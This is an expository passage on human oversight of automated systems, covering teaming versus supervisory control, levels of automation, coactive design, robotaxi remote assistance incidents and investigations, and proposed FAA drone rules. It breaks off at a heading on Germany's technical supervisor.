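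Two team members who share a goal can still work at cross purposes unless each learns promptly when the other's task has changed. *‘Human-AI Teaming’*, a review of the National Academies report, gives the example of soldiers who must secure a position while pilots destroy a target. The soldiers cannot secure the position until the target is gone, and if the enemy abandons the target, both groups' aims change.

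The National Academies expect a human-AI team to outperform its members only if the people in it can understand and predict the system, trust it appropriately, make accurate decisions with its input, and control it in time. A supervisor also needs all four abilities.

### Shneiderman's two dimensions

In 2020 the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed rating automation and human control separately, arguing that a person need not lose control as a machine does more. An airbag is highly automated and gives the driver almost no control, which is appropriate because no driver could react in time. A bicycle has little automation and gives the rider a lot of control. A phone camera has plenty of both, since it sets the focus and exposure automatically while the photographer chooses the picture, previews it and can retake it.

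The scheme encourages designers to look for ways to add automation without taking control away from the operator. It works best for tasks with several decisions, such as taking a photograph. A single decision often involves a trade-off between automation and control. For example, a missile battery either requires approval before it fires or does not, and if the software makes the decision, better displays cannot give the operator control over it.

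Shneiderman also objects to calling machines teammates. He asks whether designers can build machines that live up to the word or whether users will be "misled, deceived, and disappointed", and suggests terms such as "supertools" and "active appliances" instead. The National Academies reply that military teams have long included animals, and that team members need not have equal abilities, responsibility or authority. Both points are correct, but neither addresses what users will expect. The National Academies also acknowledge that current AI systems fall well short of the criteria for an effective teammate. They reasonably treat the idea as a target for research and design, but a manufacturer could pursue that target without calling its product a teammate.

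The two sides disagree less about authority. According to the National Academies, researchers who study teaming generally accept that a person should be in charge, for ethical and practical reasons. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, notes that the dispute over whether AI systems are teammates or tools continues. Xu takes the middle position that they may be collaborators provided that people lead and keep ultimate authority.

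### The trouble with levels

Many researchers on both sides have stopped relying on the ten-level scale of automation. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) point out that Sheridan and Verplank drew up the scale for "a single elemental decisive step". Later researchers applied it to whole systems, and Sheridan was surprised at how seriously they took it.

The scale combines work on the task, such as finding options and acting on one, with communication about the task, such as asking for approval and reporting results. A higher level also does not always give the machine more power, although the scale suggests that it does. A computer that narrows the choice to three options is at a low level, but if the person has no other way to learn of other options, the computer may in effect have made the decision by leaving out a fourth.

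The level also depends on how broadly the task is defined. In DARPA's Urban Challenge, a competition for driverless cars, a successful car completed the course without a driver but could not have gone to a shop and bought groceries. Some unsuccessful cars could follow a road but not deal with traffic, so they would count as fully autonomous if the task were only to follow an empty road. Johnson and colleagues observe that virtually any machine is fully autonomous if the task is small enough.

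At level 6, the computer is supposed to inform the person in plenty of time to stop it, yet the detailed version of the table includes no function for stopping it. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the function is missing because the table presents the work as a sequence of steps. But to stop the computer, a person has to follow what it is doing as it works.

These are good reasons not to describe a system with one number, but an operator can still use the number to know what will happen if they do nothing, which is vital at a missile battery. The National Academies keep the level of automation as one of several design choices, along with when the machine has control, how detailed the person's control is, and how authority is distributed.

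### Coactive design

Johnson and colleagues' alternative, coactive design, starts from interdependence, meaning that what one party does depends on what the other does. The task cannot proceed unless its hard dependencies are met. For example, a drone that needs approval to descend must wait for that approval. Soft dependencies, such as a warning or a progress report, are helpful but optional. Johnson and colleagues suspect that support for soft dependencies separates great teams from good ones.

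The human and the machine need matching abilities. If an operator can help a robot choose a route, the robot's navigation software has to accept suggestions, and if the operator needs to know the robot's status, the robot has to report it. A machine designed to work alone may lack both abilities, even if it is very good at the task. Johnson and colleagues borrow a comparison with musicians, who do different things in a duet than in a solo even when the notes are the same.

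A later version of the method, from 2014, sets three requirements for each point where the parties depend on each other. Observability means each can see what it needs to know about the other and the task. Predictability means each can anticipate the other's actions well enough to plan its own. Directability means each can influence what the other does.

Johnson and colleagues criticise supervisory control for assigning a task to a machine and ideally expecting it to finish without help. This is a little unfair, since the supervisor stays in contact with the machine during the task by monitoring it and intervening. But the supervisor helps mainly when something goes wrong, whereas designers using coactive design also look for ways the person and machine could help each other when all is well.

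### One task described in two ways

In this invented example, a drone searches a wooded valley for a missing hiker. It plans its route and uses a heat-sensing camera to look for people. When it detects someone, it notifies the operator, waits 20 seconds, and then descends for a closer look unless the operator objects.

On the ten-level scale, the decision to descend is at level 6. In the four-stage scheme, gathering information, analysing it and acting are all highly automated, and deciding is at level 6. An interdependence analysis instead goes through the steps of the search:

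| Step | Who can do it | How the other can help | What each must see | What each must predict | What each must be able to direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose where to search | Either, but the drone is faster | Operator adds what the family knows of the hiker's plans | Operator: the ranking of areas and the reasons. Drone: the family's information | Operator: which area comes next | Operator: move an area up or down the list |
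| Fly the route | Drone | Operator warns of a cable missing from the map | Operator: area covered and battery level. Drone: position of the cable | Operator: when the drone will turn back | Operator: close off part of the valley |
| Detect a possible person | Drone, though it misses some people under trees | Operator reviews doubtful images | Operator: near misses as well as detections | Operator: where the camera will work badly | Operator: order a second pass. Drone: request a review |
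| Descend | Drone | Operator checks for a rescue helicopter | Operator: planned descent and helicopter's position. Drone: whether the air is clear | Operator: when the descent starts. Drone: how soon a reply will come | Operator: hold or cancel. Drone: request clearance |
| Decide whether it is the hiker | Operator | Drone films from another side | Operator: live image and location. Drone: which details are unclear | Operator: how long another pass will take | Operator: choose the angle |

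An operator can learn from the level 6 description, but not from the table, that the drone will descend if they are distracted. However, the description doesn't cover whether the operator would have any basis for objecting. An operator who cannot see the helicopter would have no reason to veto the descent. Two level 6 drones could differ on this point, and one would be much more dangerous.

The table also shows a problem that changing the level would not solve. If the drone reports only its confident detections, the operator cannot catch a hiker it has overlooked. Including detections that fall just below the confidence cutoff would help, whether the drone descends automatically or waits for approval.

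Suppose the designer now removes the veto, so that the drone descends and then reports. This moves the decision from level 6 to level 7 on the scale. Before making the change, the designer can see from the table that it also removes the operator's check for a helicopter, so the drone will need its own source of information about other aircraft.

The main drawback is that the analysis identifies opportunities to help but does not show which are worth the operator's time. If each drone sends one doubtful image every two minutes and the operator takes ten seconds to review it, 12 drones will occupy the operator completely. The designer may therefore have to drop a review that is valuable with one drone when there are a dozen. The analysis also depends on the designer's judgement of who can do what, and takes much longer than choosing a number from one to ten.

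### Experiments on team structure

A 2019 experiment compared supervision with teaming. Twenty-four participants each worked with a human or an autonomous teammate to manage several simulated uncrewed vehicles defending a base. In the operator-driven structure, which represented supervisory control, the operator directed how the work was divided. In the role-driven structure, which represented teaming, each member's role determined the division. Every participant did four 30-minute trials, covering both structures at two levels of mission complexity.

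The role-driven teams did better on every measure of performance, and the operators had a lower workload. Performance was the same whether the teammate was human or autonomous, but the human teams communicated more, and participants rated human teammates higher for trust and reliability.

The result favours giving a teammate a role of its own, but it doesn't refute the supervisory model. A supervisor can also assign someone a standing area of responsibility instead of handing out each task. When the teammate is a machine, this means delegating more to the automation, which according to the lumberjack effect should by itself improve routine performance and reduce workload. To separate the benefits of teamwork from those of delegation, an experiment would have to give the machine the same authority in both conditions and vary only how much the human and machine communicate. It would also have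 to test how well each structure works when the machine is wrong.

The finding of no difference between human and autonomous teammates is weaker evidence, because the experiment divided 24 people between the two kinds of team and could easily have missed a moderate difference.

Another experiment tested team-support software with twenty-eight military personnel. They completed ten missions, alternating between missions with and without the software, which prompted them to switch tasks and let them divide the work flexibly. With the software, they performed better relative to their workload, though the benefit varied by role and team. Their messages also had a more positive tone and contained more language associated with insight. This suggests that flexible allocation can help, but the prompts may have caused some or all of the improvement.

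*Human–Autonomy Teaming*, a review of the empirical research, reports that researchers know much less about what makes these teams succeed than about what makes human teams succeed. The experiments so far give designers reason to try clear roles and flexible allocation, but not to expect that calling a machine a teammate will improve its performance.

### The five functions reconsidered

People still need to plan, but more of the planning happens before the operator's shift. The commanders who directed a hundred robots could work quickly because their team had prepared the plays in advance. When a machine chooses its own methods, the person mainly plans the goal, the limits and the stopping conditions. A manager or engineer may set these for a whole fleet, leaving the operator to plan only for exceptions.

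Teaching also remains part of the human's role, but it becomes more of a conversation. Unlike a set point of 150 degrees, the instruction "search the valley thoroughly" is ambiguous, so a system that asks what "thoroughly" means may avoid a wasted search. Developers take on some of the teaching. Tsamados and colleagues note that developers regularly update foundation models, sometimes using feedback from people. An update may improve a system on average but make an operator's knowledge of its behavior out of date, so someone has to tell the operator what has changed.

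Monitoring changes the most. Given the evidence on vigilance, continuous watching is a poor choice for a system that rarely fails, so monitoring has to take other forms. The machine can report its own difficulties, a second program can check it, a fleet manager can watch for patterns, or someone can examine a sample of its work later. But a machine cannot report an error it has not detected, and a later review may find an error too late. People therefore still have to monitor, mostly by checking selected results and making sure that the automatic checks work.

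How much people still intervene depends on the time available. In ordinary airline flying, pilots still intervene routinely. Pritchett said that technical malfunctions occur on about 20% of normal commercial flights and that pilots typically deal with them quietly. A designer who looks only at accidents will overlook the malfunctions that pilots resolved, which far outnumber those they could not.

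People can't intervene in individual actions that a system takes at machine speed. A NATO working group cited by the National Academies listed five conditions for meaningful human control: the person must have freedom of choice, be able to affect the system, have time to do so, understand the situation well enough, and be able to predict how the system will behave. With a stop button, a person may be able to affect the system but not have time to do so. If software takes ten actions a second and a person needs five seconds to notice a problem and press the button, the software will have taken 50 actions by then.

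A designer can let the person intervene earlier. The software might require permission before any irreversible action, or stop automatically after a set number of changes. The person then controls the limits instead of the individual actions. They can also stop the next batch, which helps if an error would otherwise repeat, but not if the harm comes from a single irreversible mistake.

Learning becomes more important, but it is increasingly the organisation's responsibility. When faults are rare, one operator may see only a few a year, so an employer has to collect cases from all its operators. A lesson can also spread faster than it could among people, because a software change affects every machine at once, as Waymo's did after the San Francisco power cut.

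The five functions therefore still cover the work, but one person at one console no longer performs them all. An employer who measures only the operator will miss a bad limit that an engineer set months earlier or a lesson that the company never passed on.

### Words and design decisions

Some of this dispute is about words. If two proposals give a drone the same authority, displays and communication, calling it a teammate in one and a supervised system in the other makes no technical difference. But the name may change how people behave. Someone who thinks of a machine as a colleague may trust it to report its own problems, even if its designers never gave it that ability.

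"Human in the loop" causes similar confusion. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, distinguish a loop that carries information from one that carries control. A friend who keeps you in the loop normally just sends you news, whereas a control loop also carries instructions back to the machine. A company could therefore put someone "in the loop" who receives every report but can change nothing. Wilson and colleagues recommend asking what the person can see, when they can intervene, and whether intervening has any meaningful effect. They also reject Shneiderman's reversal of the phrase, which puts computers in the loop and people at the centre, because it still reduces many different arrangements to a loop.

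Other disagreements, such as who may reassign work, do lead to different machines. NASA's requirements give this power to the operator, whereas researchers on "mixed-initiative" systems would let either side start a change. A mixed-initiative drone might take over the search plan when it classifies the operator as overloaded. This could save time in an emergency, but the operator might not realise that the plan has changed.

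Designers also have to decide how human the machine should seem. Some teaming researchers study "teammate-likeness", which includes whether people see an agent as benevolent and emotive. A designer who follows Shneiderman would avoid encouraging that impression, which is probably safer because the machine cannot care about the operator. Features that help with coordination, such as showing a plan or asking for a missing fact, do not require a personality.

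Finally, a designer has to decide what the machine should do when an order conflicts with its information. Suppose the operator of the search drone tells it to descend, but its sensors indicate a cable below. The drone could obey and display a warning, or hover and ask for confirmation. Hovering gives the operator a chance to correct a mistake, but wastes time if there is no cable. Both designs leave the operator in charge, so calling the operator a "supervisor" or a "teammate" is not enough to choose between them. The designer needs to know how often the sensors are wrong, how long the operator takes to answer, and how long the drone can wait.

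## Remote assistants who answer when the vehicle asks

When a robotaxi's software cannot confidently choose an action, it can send a question to a person in a distant office. This person, called a remote assistant, gives the vehicle information or advice while the software keeps driving. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) compares the job at Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, to that of a dispatcher who advises human truckers. The truck acts on a suggestion only if its software finds a safe way to do so.

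### One request from start to finish

Waymo, the leading US robotaxi company, described its procedure in a February 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey. When something blocks a car's lane, for example, the software may send a request even if it could confidently continue alone, because Waymo treats a second opinion as an extra safeguard. The request goes to an assistant who is free and certified for that type of question. The simplest questions are whether the car is empty or clean, and harder ones include how to get around an obstacle.

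The assistant then has to look at the scene. At Zoox, another robotaxi company, the assistant's screen shows what the car's sensors detect and what the software plans to do. Waymo's assistants reply within "a matter of seconds" on average, including transmission and thinking time. Meanwhile, the software keeps driving and working on the problem, and Waymo reports that the software resolves the vast majority of its requests before anyone answers.

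If an answer arrives, the software can follow it, postpone it or reject it. In one case Waymo recorded on video, an assistant suggested a path, but the car waited because a cyclist was about to enter that path. Once the road was clear, the car backed up to make room. The assistant then proposed rejoining the road, and the car did so. After each exchange, the assistant returns to a pool, and their next request may come from a different car in a different city.

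A senior group, the Event Response Team, handles collisions, police and towing. In January 2026, a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph near a school in Santa Monica braked but still hit a nine-year-old who had stepped out between stopped vehicles. The child had minor injuries. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), an assistant in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb. The software braked by itself, and no remote assistant could have answered a question in time to help.

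### How the job differs from driving and watching

In remote driving, a distant person steers, brakes or accelerates in real time. Tesla allows this as a last resort, to move a car out of an awkward position without waiting for someone to reach it. According to Tesla's letter to Markey, an operator can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. Before resorting to remote driving, the operator can suggest a path, change the destination, restart the system or nudge the car a short distance forwards or backwards.

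Waymo has a more limited tool for a car that has stopped beside the shoulder of a fast road. A member of the Event Response Team can prompt the car to roll forward at 2 mph, with fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

Transmission delay matters much more in remote driving than in remote assistance, because a remote driver has to steer using out-of-date images. The same problem made steering an arm on the moon so difficult. A car that has stopped to wait for a yes or no from a remote assistant doesn't move during the delay. With a delay of 300 milliseconds, a remotely driven car travels 1.3 metres at 10 mph, and 4.7 metres at 35 mph, before the driver sees where it was, so Tesla's speed limit removes much of the danger.

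Remote assistance also differs from continuous monitoring. In Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company's head of operations rejects a comparison between its assistants and aircraft dispatchers because dispatchers follow a flight from beginning to end. Waymo's assistants do not watch a car or a group of cars for signs of trouble. Tesla's operators watch a queue of requests and connect only to the cars that the company's software assigns them. Zoox monitors its fleet, but its assistants offer guidance only when a car requests it.

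Most of the five supervisory functions are therefore missing from the assistant's job. The passenger chooses the destination and the software plans the trip. Nobody in the pool monitors a particular car, so an assistant cannot intervene in a mistake that the software has not detected. Suggesting a path is a kind of teaching, but the suggestion applies only once. Learning mostly happens elsewhere in the company. Motional, for example, can use the paths its assistants have reviewed to train the software. The assistant's main task is closer to diagnosis, the sixth function on Sheridan's longer list, and it begins when the software requests help.

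This division of work allows a small staff to support a large fleet. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. This ratio is not a fan-out, because no assistant looks after a fixed group of 43 cars and some of the cars are parked. The staffing level still limits how much help each trip can receive. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, while Waymo's cars complete more than 400,000 paid trips. If the assistants were never idle and did nothing else, they could spend an average of no more than about 106 seconds on each trip. The real average must be lower, because they take breaks and keep some capacity in reserve.

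### Senator Markey's investigation

Senator Edward J. Markey sent 14 questions to seven companies on 3 February 2026. He asked how often remote assistants help the vehicles, whether they ever drive them, where they work, how the companies screen and train them, how long messages take to arrive, and whether remote assistance had contributed to any crashes. He published the findings in March in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

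The table draws on the companies' letters and on figures that some of them later gave Markey's staff. The delays are for a message travelling one way and do not include the time a person takes to answer.

| Company | What the remote worker can do | Reported delay |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | None given |
| May Mobility | Suggest a driving choice or approve the vehicle's own | 100–140 ms; 500 ms at worst |
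| Motional | Approve the vehicle's plan or suggest a path | 300 ms from the vehicle, 80 ms to it |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Advise, change the path, drive at up to 10 mph | None given |
| Waymo | Answer questions, suggest a path | Median of 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad |
| Zoox | Assess the scene, suggest a path | 333 ms at worst |

Markey's report criticises the lack of a common limit on delay and argues that out-of-date information could lead to dangerous advice. It cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a similar threshold for remote assistance. The companies reply that their software remains in control and checks each suggestion against current conditions. The companies have the better argument for most requests, because a person needs several seconds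 to understand the scene and an extra tenth of a second adds little to that.

Waymo was the only one of the seven with assistants abroad. About half of its assistants work in the Philippines and need a Philippine driving licence, not an American one. Markey considers this a safety risk because traffic rules differ between the two countries. Waymo replies that it trains these assistants on American road rules and leaves the most complex tasks to staff in the United States. Comparing the two groups' error rates would be the most direct way to settle the question, but neither side gives them.

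None of the companies disclosed how often people help their vehicles. Waymo calls the figures trade secrets and argues that a raw count of requests would reveal little because its software resolves most of them itself. It also says that requests per mile have fallen substantially. May Mobility says such figures could mislead because companies measure them differently. Motional came closest to an answer, reporting that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. This shows that the mix of problems has changed, but not whether the total number of interactions has fallen.

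Waymo is right that a count of requests could mislead, but it could publish more meaningful figures, such as the number of answers per 1,000 miles and the share of answers that changed what the car did. Without them, outsiders cannot calculate neglect time, judge whether 70 people are enough, or tell whether Markey is right that the cars "still rely heavily on human intervention". His report bases this claim on the companies' secrecy, which is weak evidence because a company with a very low rate might also want to hide it from competitors.

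### A wrong answer about a school bus

All seven companies assured Markey that their software would ignore unsafe advice. A case in Austin, Texas, shows that this protection can fail. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (NTSB, 2026) gives a preliminary account.

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street, an undivided road with two through lanes in each direction. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were extended. Texas law requires drivers in both directions to stop for these signals. An empty Waymo car coming from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then overtook the bus in the lane beside it.

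The Waymo car's software sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While the Waymo waited for a reply, another car passed it on the right. The assistant, who worked in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus, five of them ordinary passenger cars, and nobody was hurt.

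Markey asks in his report whether the assistant had an American driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered an outdated picture. The assistant was in Michigan, so the overseas offices cannot be to blame. A delayed picture is also unlikely to be the explanation, because the bus still had its stop arms out when the car drove past. The NTSB has not explained why the assistant answered "No" or determined a probable cause. The safety researcher Philip Koopman expected the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months (Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*).

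The software can check an assistant's suggested path better than it can check the assistant's identification of an object. The car's sensors can independently establish whether a cyclist is in the suggested path. But the software requests an identification when its own evidence is inconclusive, so it has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer.

The software could still give some weight to its original suspicion. Suppose it puts the chance of an active school bus at 90%, and assistants answer such questions correctly 98% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is

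(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 16%

This is far too high for the car to proceed, even though the assistant is very reliable. If the software had started at 50%, the chance would fall to 2%. The NTSB has not said how confident Waymo's software was, and these numbers are invented, but they show why a car should not treat every answer as final. It could wait until the bus moves or ask a second person, although two people looking at the same poor image may make the same mistake.

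The wording of the question may also have contributed. A "No" could mean that the vehicle is not a school bus, or that it is one but its signals are off. Two separate questions would have shown which part the assistant got wrong and might have prompted another look at the stop arms.

The incident happened after Waymo had tried to fix the problem. In December 2025, Waymo issued a recall for a software update, which it said had reached all affected vehicles by mid-November. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the update was adequate. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles. Most of the violations occurred after the update. Schools in Austin had recorded 19 violations and those in Atlanta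 six. Waymo responded that it had received no school-bus citation since March 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports.

Investigators have not published how many of these violations involved a remote assistant, so the Austin case shows that the check on human advice can fail, but not how often. It also does not show that Waymo's cars would be safer without assistants, because nobody has reported how many times an assistant's correct answer prevented a violation.

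### The San Francisco power cut

In Austin, the remote assistant gave the wrong answer. During the San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025, remote assistants answered many requests too late because so many cars sent confirmation requests at dark traffic lights. Waymo said it had introduced these confirmations as a precaution early in its deployment and was now adapting them to a larger fleet.

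Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that, at a regulator's conference in January, Waymo would not say how many cars had stalled. Waymo later told the California Public Utilities Commission that its cars had made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the affected area. In over 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself. The company suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

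*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) notes that 829 Waymo cars were operating in the area between noon and 11 p.m., an average of almost two long stops per car. The 96% figure shows how the stops ended but not how long they lasted, so a car that blocked a junction for half an hour and then drove away would count as a success. The detailed records are confidential, so the city could not check.

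The city's records suggest that some of the stops had serious effects. Officials identified 42 incidents involving autonomous vehicles that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire crew's route to a burning building, and one city transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. The city believes it missed some incidents because its staff were busy with the emergency.

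Emergency dispatchers also called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent a total of 2 hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes. A company's staffing plan therefore has to cover calls from people as well as requests from cars, and both are likely to surge at the same time. Since July 2026, California law has required companies to connect first responders to a human operator within 30 seconds.

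KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), an account of a March city hearing, reports that Waymo's roadside staff or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars. Waymo counted two more that first responders had to move by hand, but the city had documented at least four such incidents.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed and that the problem was an "operational management failure". That fairly describes the staffing and the hotline, but the software's design was also partly responsible, because it determined when the cars asked for help and where they waited. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith speculates about two other possible causes. The company may have sorted and assigned the requests poorly, or the cars may have rejected every suggestion they received. Waymo's published explanation mentions only the spike in requests and the resulting backlog.

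The companies describe their vehicles as safe even if nobody answers. Aurora requires a truck that gets no reply to carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the freeway. In San Francisco, however, cars idled in the street while they waited for a reply. This may have been safe for the car and its passengers, but not for someone waiting for an ambulance. Safety assessments of remote assistance should therefore include what the vehicle does while it waits, along with how quickly and accurately people respond.

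Waymo's director of product management said the company can now message its whole fleet about a regional power cut, so cars at dark traffic lights "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026)). The company also told the hearing that it had improved its ability to add staff during major incidents, but could not say how many people it had added.

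### What a good assistant has to do

Assistants first have to understand the vehicle's situation quickly. A few seconds may be enough to confirm that a car is empty, but the laboratory work described earlier suggests that choosing a path through moving traffic takes longer. Employers should therefore set a separate time target for each type of question, based on how long assistants need to answer it reliably.

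They also have to answer a narrow question correctly, and some mistakes are much worse than others. Suppose two assistants are each asked 1,000 times whether a school bus's signals are active, the signals are active half the time, and each assistant makes 20 mistakes. One wrongly answers "No" every time and sends 20 cars past children, while the other wrongly answers "Yes" and keeps 20 cars waiting unnecessarily. Both are right 98% of the time, so an employer has to count the two kinds of error separately, as in the hit and false-alarm rates used for monitors.

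Waymo judges its assistants by correctness and handling time. Motional judges its assistants by whether they complete the interaction and how long they take to connect and resolve it. Tesla's team leads audit a random sample of cases, while May Mobility's managers also observe assistants during their shifts. These measures are sensible, but speed and accuracy can conflict. If an assistant takes ten more seconds to look for a school bus's stop arm, handling time gets worse, and the check usually confirms the assistant's first impression.

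Assistants need to know to refuse when the camera view is too poor to support an answer or the path the car proposes is a bad idea. A refusal, such as "I can't tell", should then count as a correct response, and the car should stay where it is or pass the question to someone more senior. Waymo withdraws an assistant's certification immediately after a mistake and requires retraining. This could encourage caution, but only if the company does not treat a refusal as a mistake.

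Employers can test all three abilities with recorded events, which Waymo already uses in training. Some recordings should have no clear answer, and in others the car should propose a path the assistant ought to reject. Since a real assistant may approve dozens of harmless requests in a row, the test should also include long runs of easy cases before a difficult one. A short test of only hard cases would be a poor measure of the complacency that sets in when the answer is nearly always yes.

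Fatigue is another reason to test people late in a shift. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts, day or night, with breaks. May Mobility's assistants work just under seven hours per shift, not counting breaks, and must rest for ten minutes after every 75 minutes of work. Waymo lets its assistants log out whenever they are tired, and the system gives their requests to someone else. This is an advantage of sharing requests among a pool of assistants over assigning each assistant a fixed group of cars, although taking a break is harder when hundreds of cars are waiting.

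### Proposals for testing and regulation

In his 2026 essay *Backroom Drivers*, the legal scholar Matthew Wansley argues that remote helpers have a safety-critical role even if they only give advice. They can misunderstand a situation or get tired, the connection can fail, and a surge of requests can overwhelm them. He wants regulators to look for unreasonable risks in advance but let companies decide how to manage them. He proposes adversarial audits, emergency simulations and emergency geofencing, according to the abstract quoted in *Wansley on Backroom Drivers* (Solum, 2026).

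An adversarial audit could send assistants misleading scenes without warning and record their answers and how the cars respond. This would go further than the audit Waymo commissioned in 2025 from TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company. TÜV SÜD's auditors spent several days at a remote assistance site and confirmed that Waymo's practices followed the industry's guidelines. Following good procedures makes errors less likely, but it does not show how often assistants give wrong answers or how many of those the software catches.

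An emergency simulation could flood a company with requests while emergency services call its hotline, to test the two queues that failed in San Francisco. The city has asked for something similar, including joint exercises and emergency plans that expand with the fleet. The need is becoming more pressing as Waymo's fleet grows. The nearly 3,000 vehicles in NHTSA's inquiry were about three-quarters of the cars Waymo owned by November 2026, which implies a fleet of nearly 4,000.

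Geofencing means setting a boundary on a map that vehicles may not cross. It could keep robotaxis away from a fire without an assistant having to redirect each one. San Francisco's fire and emergency departments asked Waymo to connect their "avoid the area" notices directly to its software. At the March hearing, Waymo's representative was willing to discuss the idea but would not commit to it.

Missy Cummings, who helped add waiting time to the fan-out formula, also argued after the blackout that regulators need to address how companies use remote operations (Insurance Journal, *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025). Markey asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's practices and said he was preparing legislation (Axios, *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*). Rules on where assistants work or what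 licence they hold would be easy to enforce, but would not have prevented the error in Austin. Regulators would learn more from the rate of wrong answers, the longest waits and the number of cars that stopped in traffic while they waited.

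## Roles written into rules for vehicles, drones, ships and reactors

The robotaxi companies largely decided for themselves what a remote assistant does, but regulators of drones, ships and reactors, and of driverless cars in Germany, have tried to define the human role in their rules. Each regulator has to decide who is responsible for the operation, what that person must monitor, how many machines one person may oversee, and what qualification the job requires.

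### Drones without pilots

In the United States, a small commercial drone legally has a pilot even when software does most of the flying. Part 107 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) makes a "remote pilot in command" directly responsible for the flight and gives that person final authority over it. The remote pilot must hold a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

On 7 August 2025, the FAA proposed a separate rule, Part 108, for drones that fly beyond the sight of their operators, for uses such as package delivery, farming and aerial surveying. The proposal divides the pilot's job between two people, neither of whom needs a pilot's certificate. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, an operations supervisor is responsible for overall safety and security, including staff training, and a flight coordinator directly oversees the flights and intervenes if necessary.

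DroneXL's *New FAA Drone Rules Part 108 Explained* (2025) quotes the preamble, in which the FAA calls the supervisor "directly responsible for and the final authority" over all the company's drones. Part 107 uses almost the same words for the pilot of a single drone, but the supervisor doesn't fly the drones and may be asleep when one has a problem. The FAA describes the change as a "corporate responsibility model", in which the company must meet the safety requirements and ensure its staff are qualified.

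The FAA's proposed Part 108 would give the coordinator few controls. It would rule out joysticks, pedals and throttles, and allow buttons or a touchscreen only for simple commands such as a change of speed, altitude or heading. A coordinator could therefore tell a drone to climb away from a crane but could not fly it around the crane by hand. Some commenters objected that this removes human intervention as a safety backstop and would stop companies that rely on skilled pilots from operating, according to DLA Piper's *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025). The objection is reasonable for a pilot who inspects one power line at a time and flies by hand every day, but much weaker for someone who oversees twenty delivery drones, because that person would be out of practice and steering from delayed images.

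Some flights might have no coordinator. The fact sheet lists the position as required, but according to DroneXL, the company needs a coordinator only if the manufacturer's operating instructions call for one. If a manufacturer designs a drone to fly without a coordinator and the FAA accepts this, nobody has to monitor the flight, though the operations supervisor would still be responsible for it.

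The manufacturer's instructions also have to state how many aircraft one coordinator can handle, but the manufacturer has a commercial reason to state a high number and knows less than its customers do about their weather and staff. *The BVLOS Rulemaking* (Nilsson, 2025) explains that a company may not give coordinators more aircraft than they can safely manage in normal and emergency conditions. This rules out a number that is safe only on quiet days. The FAA would judge proposals to fly several drones case by case.

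The proposal does set some fixed limits, but they apply to a company's whole fleet rather than to each coordinator. Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained* lists a maximum of 100 aircraft for a company with a package delivery permit, 25 for aerial surveying and 10 for farming. A company with 100 drones could comply with 50 coordinators on duty or with two, as long as the ratio was safe. Companies that want larger fleets can apply for an operating certificate, which involves closer FAA oversight.

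Coordinators would need at least five hours' experience with the particular model in the past 12 months. That may be enough to learn the commands, but probably not to learn to recognize problems. If a drone needs help once every 50 flying hours on average, someone who oversees one for five hours has about a 10% chance of seeing that happen. The drone company DroneUp opposes dropping the remote pilot role and wants more comprehensive training for coordinators. Training with simulated faults could partly make up for the lack of experience with real ones, whether the trainees are called pilots or coordinators.

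The proposed limits on working hours are also lenient towards employers. Staff could be on duty for up to 14 hours a day and 50 hours a week, but must have ten hours' continuous rest before a shift and one day off a week. A 14-hour shift may suit someone who answers occasional requests, but not someone who has to watch a display on which little happens.

The final rule could change all of this. Ryan (2026) reported on 3 December, in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, that the rule had been under White House review since 10 July. The law requires the FAA to issue it by 7 December 2026.

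### Germany's technical supervisor

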